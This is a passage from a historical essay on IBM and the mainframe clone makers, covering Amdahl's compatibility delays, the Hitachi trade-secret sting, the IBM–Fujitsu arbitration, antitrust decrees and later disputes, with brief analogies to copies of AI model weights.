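| March 1983 | Date of IBM's *Principles of Operation* for 370-XA. IBM ships MVS/XA that year |
| August 1983 | Datapro writes that the 580 "will provide" 31-bit addressing |
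| November 1983 | Datapro lists MVS/XA among the operating systems for 470V/7 models |
| August 1984 | Datapro lists MVS/XA for all seven 580 models |
| September 1985 | Datapro calls the 580's data and instruction formats completely compatible with 370-XA |

Datapro's *Amdahl 580 Series* (1982) records Amdahl's promise, made about 17 months before the date on IBM (1983), the manual that defined the new architecture. Five months after that date, Datapro's *Amdahl 580 Systems* (1983) still used the future tense for the feature, which suggests that the 580 did not yet have it. Datapro's *Amdahl 580 Systems* (1984) lists the feature 17 months after the manual's date. The best estimate of Amdahl's delay on the 580 is therefore between five and 17 months.

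Amdahl's delay in matching 370-XA may have been longer. The 1984 report lists MVS/XA for a model that Amdahl had not yet delivered, and it still describes some of the work on 370-XA as a plan. Datapro's *Amdahl 580 Systems* (1985), published 30 months after IBM's manual, is the first of these reports to describe the 580 as completely compatible. Datapro's November 1983 listing for the 470V/7 may also have been a promise of future support.

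NAS, which sold Hitachi's machines, also had to follow IBM. Datapro's *NAS Advanced Systems* (1980) described NAS's range as compatible with IBM's microcode enhancements. But NAS was still adding to its microcode in August 1985, when it released four functions to support IBM's VM operating system (*NAS Advanced Systems*, 1985).

370-XA hurt the clone makers, but it also removed a limit that was a serious problem for large customers. IBM could reasonably say that it had no duty to stop improving its machines while others caught up. Rivals could reply that IBM was changing a standard the whole industry relied on, and that it knew about each change long before they did. Both points are true, so the harm a change did to clone makers is weak evidence that IBM made the change to harm them.

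### PL/S and the source code

IBM wrote much of MVS in its own programming language, PL/S, and refused to let customers or competitors have the compiler, which translates PL/S into machine instructions. It gave customers the source code for large parts of the operating system, so they could see how it worked. But to change anything, they had to edit the assembler code the compiler had produced, a long listing of individual instructions. When IBM changed the PL/S original and sent out a new listing, the old edits might no longer fit.

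The Rand Corporation, an American research institute that made extensive changes to IBM's operating systems, got around this by writing its own compiler. Its programmers worked from public documents and from the code IBM had sent to customers. Rand announced the result at a meeting of IBM users in August 1976. IBM responded that the language was proprietary. Rand agreed not to distribute the compiler, but admitted no wrongdoing and kept using it.

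In 1983 IBM went further and adopted an "object code only" policy, under which it supplied new software only in the form that the machine runs, without the source code. According to Amdahl's 1982 manual, MVS/SP Assist replaced one of IBM's modules, patched others, and relied on knowledge of IBM's coding conventions to run faster. Without the source code, a clone maker's engineers would have to work out such details from the machine instructions.

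The policy also affected other companies. In July 1987 Karen Gullo and David Brousell reported on it in the trade magazine *Datamation* under the headline "IBM Source Code Policy Is Raising Cain with Vendors". Many of IBM's customers had modified the operating system themselves, and they lost this ability too.

Withholding the source code and keeping the PL/S compiler private served mainly to give IBM control. Software that customers have not altered is easier to repair and update, but IBM could have supplied the source code and refused to service altered copies. Keeping the compiler private did nothing for customers. The argument for it rests on property, since IBM had paid to develop the compiler and was entitled to value it as a competitive advantage.

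It is harder to say how much IBM's changes slowed the clone makers. Amdahl made its machines compatible with 370-XA after 1983. By then it had Macrocode, which made it less dependent on patching IBM's software, and IBM withdrew its source code gradually.

### Prices, new models and Magnuson

The 3033 threatened Amdahl because of its price as well as its microcode. It offered almost twice the performance of IBM's previous large model at a price about 12 per cent higher, or nearly 1.8 times the performance per dollar. In January 1980 Datapro estimated that the 470V/6 had about 1.5 times the performance of that older model for a similar price, a lower estimate than it had given in 1977. By that estimate, the 3033 eliminated Amdahl's advantage in performance per dollar.

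Amdahl cut its prices and announced the faster 470V/7 in the same month. It delivered the first one in August 1978, five months after the first 3033. IBM had received so many orders that some customers had to wait until 1980. The wait helped the clone makers, who could typically deliver within 30 to 60 days of an order, according to Datapro's July 1982 survey.

IBM and Amdahl kept responding to each other's announcements. In November 1979 IBM introduced a cheaper version of the 3033 and cut prices on its existing machines. Four days later Amdahl cut prices on the whole 470 range and announced another model, the 470V/7B. This competition lowered prices considerably. In October 1981 Amdahl listed its 5870 with 24 megabytes of memory and 16 channels at $5.6 million. By August 1984 a 5870 with the same memory and number of channels cost $4.22 million, 25 per cent less.

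Customers of both companies gained from this, and may also have got new machines sooner. In *Get Ready for Major Changes* (1978), the newsletter EDP Analyzer predicted that IBM could not delay its next generation much longer, because the pressure from plug-compatible processors was "getting too intense".

Some clone makers did not survive the competition. Magnuson Computer Systems, founded in 1977, sold machines that competed with the 4300 series, IBM's smaller mainframes. Their design made it easy to add new IBM functions, and Datapro wrote in July 1982 that Magnuson had an excellent reputation. The 29 Magnuson users in that year's survey gave it 3.37 out of 4 for overall satisfaction, against 3.15 for the IBM 4300, though its processors scored lower for reliability (3.34 against 3.78). Magnuson had sold well while IBM was slow to deliver, but IBM then caught up, brought out new models and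 lowered its prices. Magnuson declared bankruptcy in March 1983.

Magnuson had kept up with IBM technically and satisfied its customers. It failed because a clone maker needs a price advantage to persuade people to leave IBM, and IBM could remove that advantage. A larger company could better afford to lose money for a while. Fujitsu backed Amdahl, and a large chip maker backed NAS. Datapro's 1984 survey covered only three clone makers that were still in business: Amdahl, IPL and NAS.

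In 1971, IBM had cut prices where it faced competition and raised them elsewhere, which its critics could cite against it. But Magnuson's bankruptcy alone does not show that IBM did the same to Magnuson or sold its own machines at a loss, because companies are supposed to cut prices in response to cheaper rivals, and some of those rivals will fail.

IBM kept most of the market. EDP Industry Report (1985) put IBM's share of revenue from large systems, including peripherals, at 73.0 per cent in 1984, down from 74.2 per cent the year before. The ten other vendors of large systems, some of which did not make clones, had the rest.

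### The hold of the operating system

A company that replaced its IBM processor with an Amdahl usually remained IBM's customer. It still needed a licence for IBM's program products and had to follow IBM's schedule of new releases. It also paid Amdahl for help with IBM's software. In January 1982 Amdahl charged $1,450 a month for programming support on a 5860 running MVS.

IBM could make this position uncomfortable. One Amdahl user complained to Datapro that without an IBM processor it seemed impossible to get IBM to handle orders for manuals. A former Amdahl field engineer recalled that when MVS crashed on an Amdahl machine, IBM would blame the hardware unless the customer could reproduce the crash on an IBM machine.

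IBM could in principle have gone much further and made its operating systems refuse to run on Amdahl's 470 machines. System/370 had an instruction that reported the processor's model number, which was 0470 on those machines, and an operating system could have checked it. Blocking a rival so openly would have carried a serious legal risk, because competition law limited what IBM could do to its rivals. New instructions were easier to defend because they also had a technical purpose.

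A clone maker would have needed its own operating system to escape IBM's control. Hitachi and Fujitsu had theirs in Japan, but most IBM users elsewhere would not consider a computer that required them to rewrite many of their programs. Amdahl sold an alternative called UTS, based on Unix, but the version it offered in 1982 ran under VM, another IBM operating system, so its customers still needed IBM's software.

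A person who downloads an AI model's weights does not have this problem, because the developer cannot disable an existing copy by releasing a new version. The operator of a compatible endpoint is in a position more like Amdahl's, because the developer can add API features that the operator then has to imitate. But even this operator does not need the developer's model. IBM had a hold on the clones because their owners kept using an IBM product, and the developer of an AI model has no equivalent hold over most copies.

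Because IBM could change the operating system, advance information about the changes was also valuable. A clone maker that learned about new instructions a year before IBM published them could have a compatible machine ready much sooner. Hitachi wanted such information, and this led to the criminal case of 1982.

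## The Hitachi and Fujitsu cases over copied IBM secrets and software

In 1982 IBM confronted the two main Japanese clone makers. It helped the FBI catch Hitachi buying confidential documents about IBM's newest computers, and it accused Fujitsu of copying its operating system. The Hitachi case concerned trade secrets and went to a criminal court, while the Fujitsu dispute concerned copyright and went to private arbitrators. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. Stealing it is illegal, but anyone can use it once it is public. Copyright protects the text of a program even after publication, but not the ideas in the program or what it does.

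### The stolen workbooks

IBM designed the 308X, the series of large computers that followed the 3033, under the code name Adirondack. It recorded the design in 27 confidential workbooks, each a ring binder of 40 to 200 pages. The fullest account of what happened to them is *The Japanese Conspiracy* (Bentley, 1989), a speech to the House of Representatives in which a congresswoman read from Marvin Wolf's book of the same name. Wolf was hostile to Japanese industry and relied heavily on the prosecutors. His dates and sums are close to those in news reports and court records, so he is more reliable on these than on motives.

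Prosecutors alleged that Raymond Cadet, a computer scientist, took ten of the workbooks out of IBM in November 1980. He then joined NAS, the American company that sold Hitachi's largest machines, and his manager there, Barry Saffaie, allegedly copied the workbooks. According to the Justice Department, Saffaie flew to Japan in the summer of 1981 and delivered a set to Hitachi.

A grand jury indicted both men on 30 June 1982, but the trial court dismissed the charges because the prosecutors refused to obey its order to give material to the defence. Bentley's account ends there, but an appeals court later reversed the dismissal. Judge Alarcon (1984), in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Raymond J. Cadet*, found parts of the order invalid and sent the case back. Saffaie's lawyer had claimed to know of a document showing that everything in the workbooks was already public. The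 appeal concerned procedure, so the judges did not decide whether this was true.

Maxwell Paley, a consultant who had worked at IBM for 21 years, offered Hitachi a legitimate study of the new machines. Kenji Hayashi, a senior engineer at Hitachi, replied that he did not need it, listed the workbooks he already had, and asked for others to complete the set. Although Hitachi provided about a fifth of his firm's business, Paley telephoned a vice-president at IBM and agreed to help IBM investigate.

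In October 1981 Paley met Hayashi in Tokyo and said he might be able to find someone who could get more. Hayashi gave him three of the workbooks, to show him what to look for, and a list of other things Hitachi wanted. Richard Callahan, an IBM security man and former FBI agent who had travelled with Paley, identified the workbooks as stolen.

Hitachi mostly stood to save time by getting IBM's secrets, since it could have learned much of the same information legally by waiting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy charges strain US-Japan relations* estimated that a clone maker would need six months to a year to adapt its designs to MVS/XA, IBM's new operating system. Amdahl's delay of five to 17 months after IBM published the 370-XA manual roughly fits that estimate.

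### The FBI's front company

IBM could have sued Hitachi, but it chose to go to the Justice Department. According to Wolf, IBM feared that a lawsuit would take years and might end in a settlement that kept the theft quiet.

The FBI was already running an undercover operation against the trade in stolen electronics. As part of it, agent Alan Garretson posed as the president of Glenmar Associates, a fake consulting firm in Silicon Valley. Callahan introduced him to Hayashi in Las Vegas in November 1981. IBM supplied real documents, software and hardware for Glenmar to sell.

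The agents expected to finish in about two weeks, but they carried on for seven months to find out which senior managers at Hitachi were involved. They told Hayashi that their sources were two IBM executives close to retirement, who would deal only with someone of similar rank. Hitachi sent Kisaburo Nakazawa, the head of one of its computer factories. He promised to copy the documents by hand, because each page was stamped "IBM Secret" in red.

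Hitachi paid $250,000 for early access to a software package that it could have bought openly for $100,000 a few months later. By June 1982 IBM was refusing to supply any more, and pointed out that much of what Hitachi still wanted would soon be on sale.

On 22 June Hayashi and two colleagues went to Glenmar's office to collect more documents, and FBI agents arrested them. Time's *Now, from the FBI* reported that Hitachi had just arranged to wire $495,000 to Glenmar. This was about four fifths of the $622,000 Hitachi paid in all. The same day, customs agents boarded a flight to Tokyo and arrested an engineer from Mitsubishi Electric, which had paid Glenmar about $26,000 for IBM tapes. The FBI accused twelve Hitachi and five Mitsubishi employees of taking part in two separate conspiracies, but most of them were in Japan.

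### Hitachi's plea and settlement

Both companies admitted the payments but argued that their employees had believed Glenmar was an honest research firm. In August Hitachi announced a different defence, entrapment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hitachi charges entrapment*. Entrapment means that the authorities persuaded someone to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. Hitachi's lawyers also argued that IBM had controlled the investigation to hurt a competitor.

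The complaint about IBM had some merit. The company supplied the bait, its security officer played one of the criminals, and it stood to gain from the publicity. But the entrapment defence looks weak. Hitachi had ten of the workbooks before the FBI had any contact with it, and Hayashi had asked for more. The agents also recorded hundreds of hours of conversations, in which they repeatedly made clear that the deals were illegal.

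No judge ruled on the question, because Hitachi pleaded guilty before the court heard its motions. On 8 February 1983 Hitachi, Hayashi and the software specialist Isao Ohnishi admitted conspiring to transport stolen IBM secrets to Japan. The court fined Hitachi $10,000; Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty* gives the same figure. It fined Hayashi $10,000 and Ohnishi $4,000, and sent neither man to prison. The fines totalled $24,000, less than 4 per cent of what Hitachi had paid for the documents. The special prosecutor, Herb Hoffman, considered the public admission more important than the money.

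IBM had also sued Hitachi. A Hitachi official told The Christian Science Monitor that the talks over this suit were linked to the plea (*Hitachi says IBM issue may be met out of court*). The companies settled in the autumn of 1983. Hitachi agreed to return all the stolen material and to name everyone who had offered it IBM secrets. For five years, IBM could also inspect each new Hitachi data-processing product before it went on sale.

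Hitachi did not admit that it had used any of IBM's secrets in its products. When Wolf described the settlement, Hitachi had not compensated IBM for the large cost of the affair. It had obtained a licence for its software by 1988, when Tech Monitor, a computer-industry news service, reported that Hitachi had "its own licensed rewrite of MVS".

Hitachi's sales rose in the months after the scandal, according to Bentley, and the US Social Security Administration bought two of its IBM clones for $7 million. A government spokesman said they were cheaper than the IBM models and performed equally well. The prosecution punished Hitachi for how it had obtained IBM's information, and neither the plea nor the settlement made its machines illegal.

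### IBM's complaint against Fujitsu

Fujitsu had gone further than Amdahl and written its own version of MVS, which could run programs written for IBM's version. The German electronics company Siemens sold it in Europe as BS3000.

In October 1982, four months after the Hitachi arrests, IBM accused Fujitsu of illegally copying its programs. *The Use of Arbitration in Copyright Disputes* (Stork, 1987), a law journal article, describes the dispute, drawing on the arbitrators' published opinion. Fujitsu replied that it had designed the system itself and had used only IBM technology that was in the public domain. It also said that much of IBM's software had become an industry standard and that IBM's real aim was to eliminate competitors.

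Fujitsu's public domain argument was strong for its early software, because IBM did not register copyright in its operating systems until 1978 and Fujitsu had first shipped its system in 1976. But MVS kept changing, and to stay compatible Fujitsu had to follow later releases, which IBM did register. Its argument became weaker with each release it followed.

Neither IBM nor Fujitsu could be confident of winning in court. When they began to negotiate, no American court had held that copyright covered an operating system. IBM also had reason to fear that the case would end up in Japan, where the law might have allowed Fujitsu to copy as much as compatibility required. The Japanese trade ministry was considering a rule that would have let it force software owners to license their products. Stork suggests that IBM may also have hesitated to sue one of its few large rivals just after the government's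 long antitrust case against IBM had ended.

IBM and Fujitsu signed an agreement in July 1983. Fujitsu admitted no infringement, but paid a lump sum for its past use of certain programs and promised to pay licence fees for future sales. IBM waived its claims over Fujitsu's past conduct. The companies also agreed to exchange the interface information they gave to customers.

This exchange was the weak part of the agreement, which did not clearly define which IBM material Fujitsu could use to develop software or how much it would pay. Fujitsu promised to respect IBM's intellectual property, but the agreement did not specify whether American or Japanese law determined what that property was. Executives from both companies would discuss any dispute, and if they could not resolve it within 60 days, it would go to binding arbitration.

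### The arbitration

IBM demanded arbitration in July 1985. It chose John Jones, a computer expert and retired railway executive, as one arbitrator, and Fujitsu chose Robert Mnookin, a law professor at Stanford. The early sessions were like a trial, with six to ten lawyers for each side and 25 to 40 company officers in the room. These sessions made little progress, so the parties brought fewer people.

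A court would normally have compared the programs and decided which infringed. Stork counts hundreds of programs in dispute, and Bühring-Uhle (1991), in *The IBM–Fujitsu Arbitration*, counts thousands. The arbitrators decided not to analyse each one. In February 1987 the companies gave them the power to impose a licence, which let them set rules for the future without first deciding who had been right.

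Jones and Mnookin issued their first order on 15 September 1987. It replaced the fees for each sale with a single payment and gave Fujitsu access to IBM's programming material under strict supervision. Tech Monitor reported at the time that they made no finding of improper conduct by Fujitsu. In November 1988 they set the sums and the detailed rules, and neither company could appeal.

### How the secured facility worked

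The arbitrators wanted Fujitsu to be able to make compatible software without copying IBM's code. In the usual method, called a "clean room", one group studies the original and describes what a compatible product must do, and a separate group writes the product from that description alone. The secured facility, in Japan, was a clean room under outside supervision.

Tech Monitor described the procedure when the arbitrators approved the building and appointed Eisuke Ikuta as its independent administrator. Fujitsu requested the manuals and source code it wanted to examine, and IBM had to deliver them. Material on a program entered the building only after IBM had released that program to customers, so Fujitsu could not get the kind of advance information Hitachi had tried to buy.

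Only named Fujitsu employees who had no other part in developing software could read the material. They could write down the interface information that the arbitrators' instructions allowed, but only on survey sheets. Neutral staff then checked each sheet against the instructions. Fujitsu could take approved sheets away and give them to its programmers, and IBM could not bring a claim over anything on them.

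The sheets could describe what a program did, but not how it did it. For example, if an application requests more memory from the operating system, a sheet might record the form of the request, where the application puts the amount it needs, and the codes for success or failure. It could not record how MVS tracks free memory, how its modules pass work to one another, or anything else about its internal design. IBM had drawn the same distinction, between architecture and implementation, for System/360 hardware.

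Even the interface information had to serve one of three purposes: running applications written for MVS, communicating with MVS systems, or sharing data on disks to a limited extent. Outside the facility, either company could study the other's freely available manuals and the machine instructions of its programs, but still had to write down the interface information it meant to use and submit it for review.

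This gave Fujitsu a way around IBM's policy of withholding source code. IBM had the same right to examine Fujitsu's programs but did not plan to use it. Jay Goldberg, the chairman of an American software trade group, called it "unthinkable" that a Japanese company should see IBM's source code while American companies could not.

Fujitsu's access ended in stages.

| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1994 | Programs that IBM released from this date on were outside the secured facility |
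| 1 January 1996 | Fujitsu could make no more requests, and the facility closed |
| 25 June 1997 | IBM owed Fujitsu no information about programs released from this date on |
| 1 January 1999 | Fujitsu lost its last right to derive information from licensed manuals or source code |
| 29 November 2002 | The arbitrators lost their power to settle disputes between the companies |

For programs that IBM released between 1994 and June 1997, Fujitsu first had to look for the information it needed in freely available manuals and the machine instructions. If these were not enough, IBM had to give Fujitsu the information or let it read specified material. This later right covered information that applications needed, but not networking or data sharing.

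### What Fujitsu paid

The 1988 ruling revealed how much money had already changed hands. Fujitsu had paid $65 million for its use of IBM's programs before 1983, and then $406.2 million in half-yearly payments from 1983 to 1987. It had paid another $124.8 million since 1987 towards a permanent licence, and now owed a final $237.2 million. In millions of dollars, the total was:

65 + 406.2 + 124.8 + 237.2 = 833.2

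Fujitsu had therefore paid $596 million, or 72 per cent of the total, before the ruling. IBM had recorded these receipts under miscellaneous items in its accounts, where nobody outside the company noticed them. Industry experts had estimated the licence fees at up to $60 million a year, but even spread over five full years, $406.2 million is more than $80 million a year.

The arbitrators also decided that Fujitsu had overpaid by $33.9 million between 1983 and 1987, and credited that amount towards the price of the permanent licence. That price was therefore about $396 million (237.2 + 124.8 + 33.9). The $406.2 million already includes the credit, so adding it to the total would count it twice.

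The credits misled at least one reporter. The day after the ruling, Tech Monitor wrote that Fujitsu had paid $158 million since 1983 and would pay $675 million more for past and future use. These figures also add up to $833 million, but the later breakdown is better because $158 million is close to the sum of the two credits (33.9 + 124.8 = 158.7), not everything Fujitsu had paid.

Access to the secured facility cost extra. Fujitsu would pay between $25.671 million and $51.342 million for existing programs and those that IBM introduced in the first year, depending on how much it used. It owed a new fee each year, so staying compatible cost more than the $833.2 million.

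### Two readings of the result

Time quoted Jonathan Fram, an analyst at the investment bank Bear Stearns, who called the settlement a "masterstroke" because IBM had got its main rival "to admit that it stole from them". IBM had won a great deal of money, along with rules that kept Fujitsu's programmers away from its code. It had also shown other companies that a compatible operating system could be expensive.

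But Fujitsu made no such admission, in the 1983 agreement or elsewhere, and the arbitrators made no finding against the company. Fram was inferring guilt from the payments. A company that thinks it will probably win may still pay to avoid the risk of losing its whole product line, although the $833 million suggests that Fujitsu took that risk seriously.

Tech Monitor considered Fujitsu the "runaway winner" because it now had a permanent licence for the existing programs, a lawful way to follow new ones for several years, and immunity if it kept to the rules. Frederick Withington, a consultant, said that Fujitsu had received "an unlimited hunting license" on IBM's territory. This was an exaggeration, since Fujitsu's access to new programs was under neutral supervision and would expire. The money mattered less to IBM than the headlines suggested. The entire $833.2 million was about 3.5 per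 cent of IBM's 1981 computer revenue, which Time had put at $24 billion.

On balance, Fujitsu got the better terms, but it had already lost business while it waited for them. Siemens was so worried about IBM's legal pressure that in 1986 it stopped selling BS3000 and advised its customers to license MVS from IBM. It then merged its clone business into a joint company, Comparex, which favoured Hitachi's machines over Fujitsu's. The dispute thus moved European sales from Fujitsu, which had admitted nothing, to Hitachi, which had pleaded guilty. Fujitsu had also talked of giving up IBM compatibility.

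Even so, both companies stayed in the market for another decade or more. Stork described them as IBM's only two competitors in compatible mainframes, apparently counting manufacturers rather than brands.

### What the remedies left out

IBM's remedies concerned money and information, and none required a clone to protect its users' data. IBM's right to inspect Hitachi's new products came closest to giving it continuing control over a copy, but that right came from a settlement over stolen secrets. IBM could not have complained under that settlement about a Hitachi computer that had faulty storage protection but used none of IBM's secrets.

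The secured facility may even have made some protections harder to copy. If IBM had fixed a subtle weakness inside MVS, the fix would have been an implementation detail, which Fujitsu's staff could not have put on a survey sheet. Fujitsu had to find and fix weaknesses in its own code, and it had good commercial reasons to do so because its customers wanted their data protected.

An AI developer that won similar terms from a copier would receive payments and perhaps a right to inspect new models. The copy would stay in use, with whatever safeguards the copier chose. To change those safeguards, the developer would have to ask for safety terms, which IBM had little reason to seek.

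The two cases are also a poor guide to what the law allowed. Because Hitachi pleaded guilty, no court considered how far IBM could go in helping the FBI against a competitor. The arbitrators did not decide which of Fujitsu's programs infringed, and their ruling bound only IBM and Fujitsu. The plea, the orders and the reports of them are still good evidence of who paid, how much, and on what conditions.

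Other companies' lawsuits answered some of the open questions. In a case between Apple and Franklin Computer, an American appeals court held in 1983 that copyright covers operating systems. Six years later, in a dispute between NEC and Intel, another court extended that protection to microcode. How far a rival may study IBM's software to run the same programs stayed in dispute for much longer. In *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LzLabs GmbH & Ors*, the English judge O'Farrell still had to consider in 2025 whether the makers of a software substitute for IBM mainframes could rely on legal rights to observe, study and test a program.

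## When competition law made IBM serve clone makers, and when it could refuse

Copyright let IBM decide who could use its operating system, MVS, and nearly every clone buyer outside Japan needed it. IBM could have crippled the clone business at any time by licensing MVS only for its own machines, but it also licensed MVS to Amdahl's and Hitachi's customers until those two companies left the market.

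IBM had a commercial reason to supply its operating system to customers who moved to an Amdahl computer, since they still paid IBM for the software. It also had to consider competition law, because a refusal would have looked like tying, which means making customers who want one product (here the operating system) also take another (the computer).

### The 1956 decree

In January 1952 the American government sued IBM for monopolising tabulating machines, which processed punched cards. IBM had about 90 per cent of sales and only leased its machines, so its new machines faced no competition from second-hand ones. On 25 January 1956 IBM settled by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to without a trial. The government's lawyers insisted that the decree cover computers as well as tabulating machines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum In Support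 Of Joint Motion To Modify The 1956 Final Judgment* (1996), they feared that it would otherwise be "obsolete before it is operative".

The decree's main purpose was to create a market in used machines. IBM had to sell its computers as well as lease them, and supply owners with spare parts and repairs. Nobody was thinking of clone makers, since System/360 was still eight years away.

Clone makers still benefited indirectly, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995) explains. A clone maker that bought an IBM mainframe had a right to the same manuals as IBM's other customers, at a reasonable price. IBM could not forbid owners to experiment with their machines or to attach other companies' products. The clone maker could therefore study the interfaces and test its own processor against the original. But these rights depended on owning the machine,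 so they were of little use before IBM began to sell a new model. The decree also did not require IBM to share manufacturing information about computers.

Another provision of the decree barred IBM from making the sale or lease of one computer product conditional on the purchase of another. This was the clone buyer's best protection against a refusal to license MVS, but IBM argued that the decree did not cover software. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that an operating system was an "attachment" to a computer, and pointed out that IBM had said computers do not work without software. The two sides still disagreed in July 1996, according to the Department's official notice of the decree's wind-down, *United States of America, Plaintiff, vs. International Business Machines Corporation, Defendant* (1996).

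Even the Department read the rule against discriminating between customers as protecting people who had bought IBM machines, new or used. No provision clearly required IBM to license MVS to someone who had bought an Amdahl machine.

Refusing would still have been a large risk for IBM. In 1969 the Department had brought a second, broader case accusing IBM of monopolising the computer industry. That case was still running when Amdahl delivered its first machine in 1975, and a refusal to serve Amdahl's customers would have given the government a new example of monopolising conduct. The Department dropped the case in 1982, conceding that it could not prove that IBM owed its dominance to illegal conduct.

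IBM could not rely on the government's view of the decree either. In 1989 and 1990 the Justice Department investigated IBM's refusal to license microcode for "split" machines, which were large computers divided into smaller ones. It concluded that IBM had not violated the decree, but a court later disagreed in a lawsuit brought by a company called Allen-Myland. Private plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

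### How the decree ended

In June 1994, IBM asked the court to end the decree. The U.S. Department of Justice interviewed or met more than 130 customers, competitors and experts, and reviewed over 120,000 pages of documents. It soon agreed to free IBM's personal computers from the decree. Its *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995) explains that IBM did not dominate the personal computer market and that its customers could switch to another supplier quickly and cheaply. The court ended this part of the decree in January 1996.

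Mainframe customers, by contrast, had written so much software for IBM's operating systems that many could not afford to leave. In its annual report for 1994, IBM estimated that these customers had invested more than $1 trillion in large-system software.

The U.S. Department of Justice therefore agreed only to end the decree gradually, on 2 July 2000 for the AS/400, IBM's mid-range computer, and on 2 July 2001 for mainframes. Its *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* argued that five years would give clone makers and others who had relied on the decree time to earn a return on their investments.

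Amdahl supported this plan, provided that the decree stayed in force in the meantime. Its support is evidence that it didn't depend on the decree alone to stay in business, though it may have thought that ordinary antitrust law, which would still apply afterwards, was enough protection.

The Department also reported that in 1994 IBM had 65 per cent of sales, by value, of systems costing more than $1 million, while Amdahl had 16 per cent and Hitachi 9 per cent. Machines built to run IBM's operating systems thus made up about 90 per cent of this market, and IBM controlled the software for all of them. The Department thought the clone makers were unlikely to grow much, because they depended on that software and so would always lag behind.

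### The 1984 undertaking

The decree helped clone makers once IBM's products were on sale, but a settlement in Europe gave them information earlier. The European Commission, which enforces competition law in what is now the European Union, opened a case against IBM in 1980 for abusing its dominant position. IBM settled in August 1984 with a voluntary undertaking. According to The Press' *IBM to help others* (1984), IBM would provide interface information within four months of announcing a new System/370 product and release technical information about its networking system so that competitors could connect to it.

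Four months was short compared with IBM's earlier delays. Under the new rule, the interface information for 370-XA would have been due in February 1982, about 13 months before the date on IBM's manual. Getting the information that much earlier could have removed most or all of Amdahl's delay of five to 17 months.

IBM's chairman, John Opel, said the concession required no significant change in how IBM did business and would not make IBM give out more information than it already gave its customers. He had good reason to reassure shareholders, and he was talking about the amount of information, while rivals cared at least as much about when they got it.

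### Evidence on whether it worked

In February 1985, *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM* (Anders and Hudson, 1985) reported that IBM had received no requests for further details of its new Sierra mainframes. Colin Overbury, who ran the Commission's computer competition division, said that "at this stage" the undertaking might not be very useful.

The lack of requests is weak evidence, because IBM had announced the Sierra series only the week before. IBM had until mid-June to disclose the details and planned to ship the machines in late 1985 at the earliest. A rival that waited for the June disclosure would still have had the information several months before the first machine shipped.

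Overbury's doubt probably had more to do with who would benefit. No European company made a serious competitor to IBM's largest computers, and a spokesman for Britain's ICL said the information would be of "limited value" to the company. Analysts expected Amdahl, Control Data and Fujitsu to use the information most. If the Commission aimed to help European manufacturers, the undertaking was a disappointment, but European customers could still gain from cheaper American and Japanese clones.

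Better evidence of its value to clone makers comes from a later lawsuit between IBM and Platform Solutions, a company that former Amdahl employees founded in 1999. Both sides agreed that the public *Principles of Operation* had left out some aspects of the architecture, that Amdahl had received information on some of these under a 1986 agreement with IBM, and that Fujitsu had a similar agreement. Platform Solutions, Inc.'s *Answer, Affirmative Defenses, and Counterclaims* adds that IBM signed Amdahl's agreement because of its commitment to the Commission. Platform Solutions had an interest in portraying IBM as open only under legal pressure, but the agreement's date is consistent with this claim. Amdahl used some of the information in programs that tested whether its processors gave the same results as IBM's.

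In December 1988 IBM extended the undertaking, though it could have given notice at the start of 1989 and left a year later. In a joint statement, IBM and the Commission called it "an effective vehicle" for settling questions about connecting other companies' machines to IBM's. Both had negotiated it, so neither was likely to call it a failure. The Associated Press' *IBM Extends Pact to Aid European Firms* described the undertaking as relatively painless for IBM and noted that it had not reduced IBM's market share.

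The undertaking seems to have helped existing clone makers keep up without bringing in new ones or weakening IBM. IBM withdrew from it on 5 July 1995, while also trying to end the American decree. But it kept sharing information, and signed a new agreement with Amdahl in 1996.

### Platform Solutions

Platform Solutions tried to revive Amdahl's business with standard hardware. Its computers were Hewlett-Packard servers with Intel Itanium processors, and its own low-level software carried out the IBM instructions. The computers could run z/OS, the successor to MVS, as well as Linux or Windows.

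Platform Solutions began asking IBM for assurances about licences in December 2000. By its account, IBM wavered for two years. In early 2003 IBM wrote that customers could license its operating system for Platform Solutions' machines if they did not infringe IBM's rights, and that it would be willing to license its patents. IBM granted the company a development licence in May 2003 and supplied two licences for z/OS in 2004. But on 24 May 2006 it refused to license its patents to the company or its operating system to the company's customers. A large technology firm that had been about to buy Platform Solutions withdrew that November.

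IBM sued Platform Solutions in late 2006 for patent infringement, theft of trade secrets, breach of contract and copyright infringement. IBM's licence prohibited users from reverse engineering the software or "otherwise" translating it, and IBM argued that running z/OS on an Itanium processor amounted to translation. Platform Solutions answered that the clause covered only reverse engineering. It added that IBM's reading would let customers run z/OS only on machines with IBM's architecture, which by then only IBM sold. It also countersued IBM for tying, and quoted the Department of Justice's warning that the government could sue if IBM tied its operating systems after the decree ended.

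Platform Solutions admitted that it had received source listings for some of Amdahl's test programs, which may have contained confidential IBM information. It denied using them and said that both sides had meant to leave them out of the deal. IBM's trade-secret claim therefore had some basis. But Platform Solutions also alleged that IBM had predicted in its own documents that it would lose about $750 million a year in hardware revenue, and that an IBM representative had told it that the hardware team did not want to see z/OS on a Hewlett-Packard machine.

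No court decided who was right. IBM bought Platform Solutions in July 2008 and the two companies dropped their claims.

### TurboHercules, T3 and the European inquiries

TurboHercules, a French company, wanted to sell support for Hercules, a free program that makes an ordinary computer behave like an IBM mainframe. TurboHercules's president, Roger Bowler, asked IBM to reconsider its refusal to help. In March 2010, IBM's chief technology officer for mainframes replied that the product would infringe many patents, and enclosed a "non-exhaustive" list of 106 patents and more than 50 published applications (Anzani, 2010).

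Some of the patent titles on the list concern protection inside the machine, including one on the use of storage keys and others on ways to isolate programs from one another. A clone that copied these newer protections could be more exposed to a patent claim than one that left them out, so by 2010 an imitator had some reason to omit them. In the 1970s, clone makers had good reason to reproduce IBM's storage protection. The letter does not show which of these features Hercules had, and IBM's aim was to stop the product, whatever protections it contained.

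T3 Technologies, an American company that sold small compatible mainframes, had joined the Platform Solutions case and continued it alone after IBM bought Platform Solutions. The court ruled against T3 in 2009. T3 and TurboHercules complained to the European Commission, which opened two investigations in July 2010, one into IBM's tying of its operating system to its mainframes and one into maintenance.

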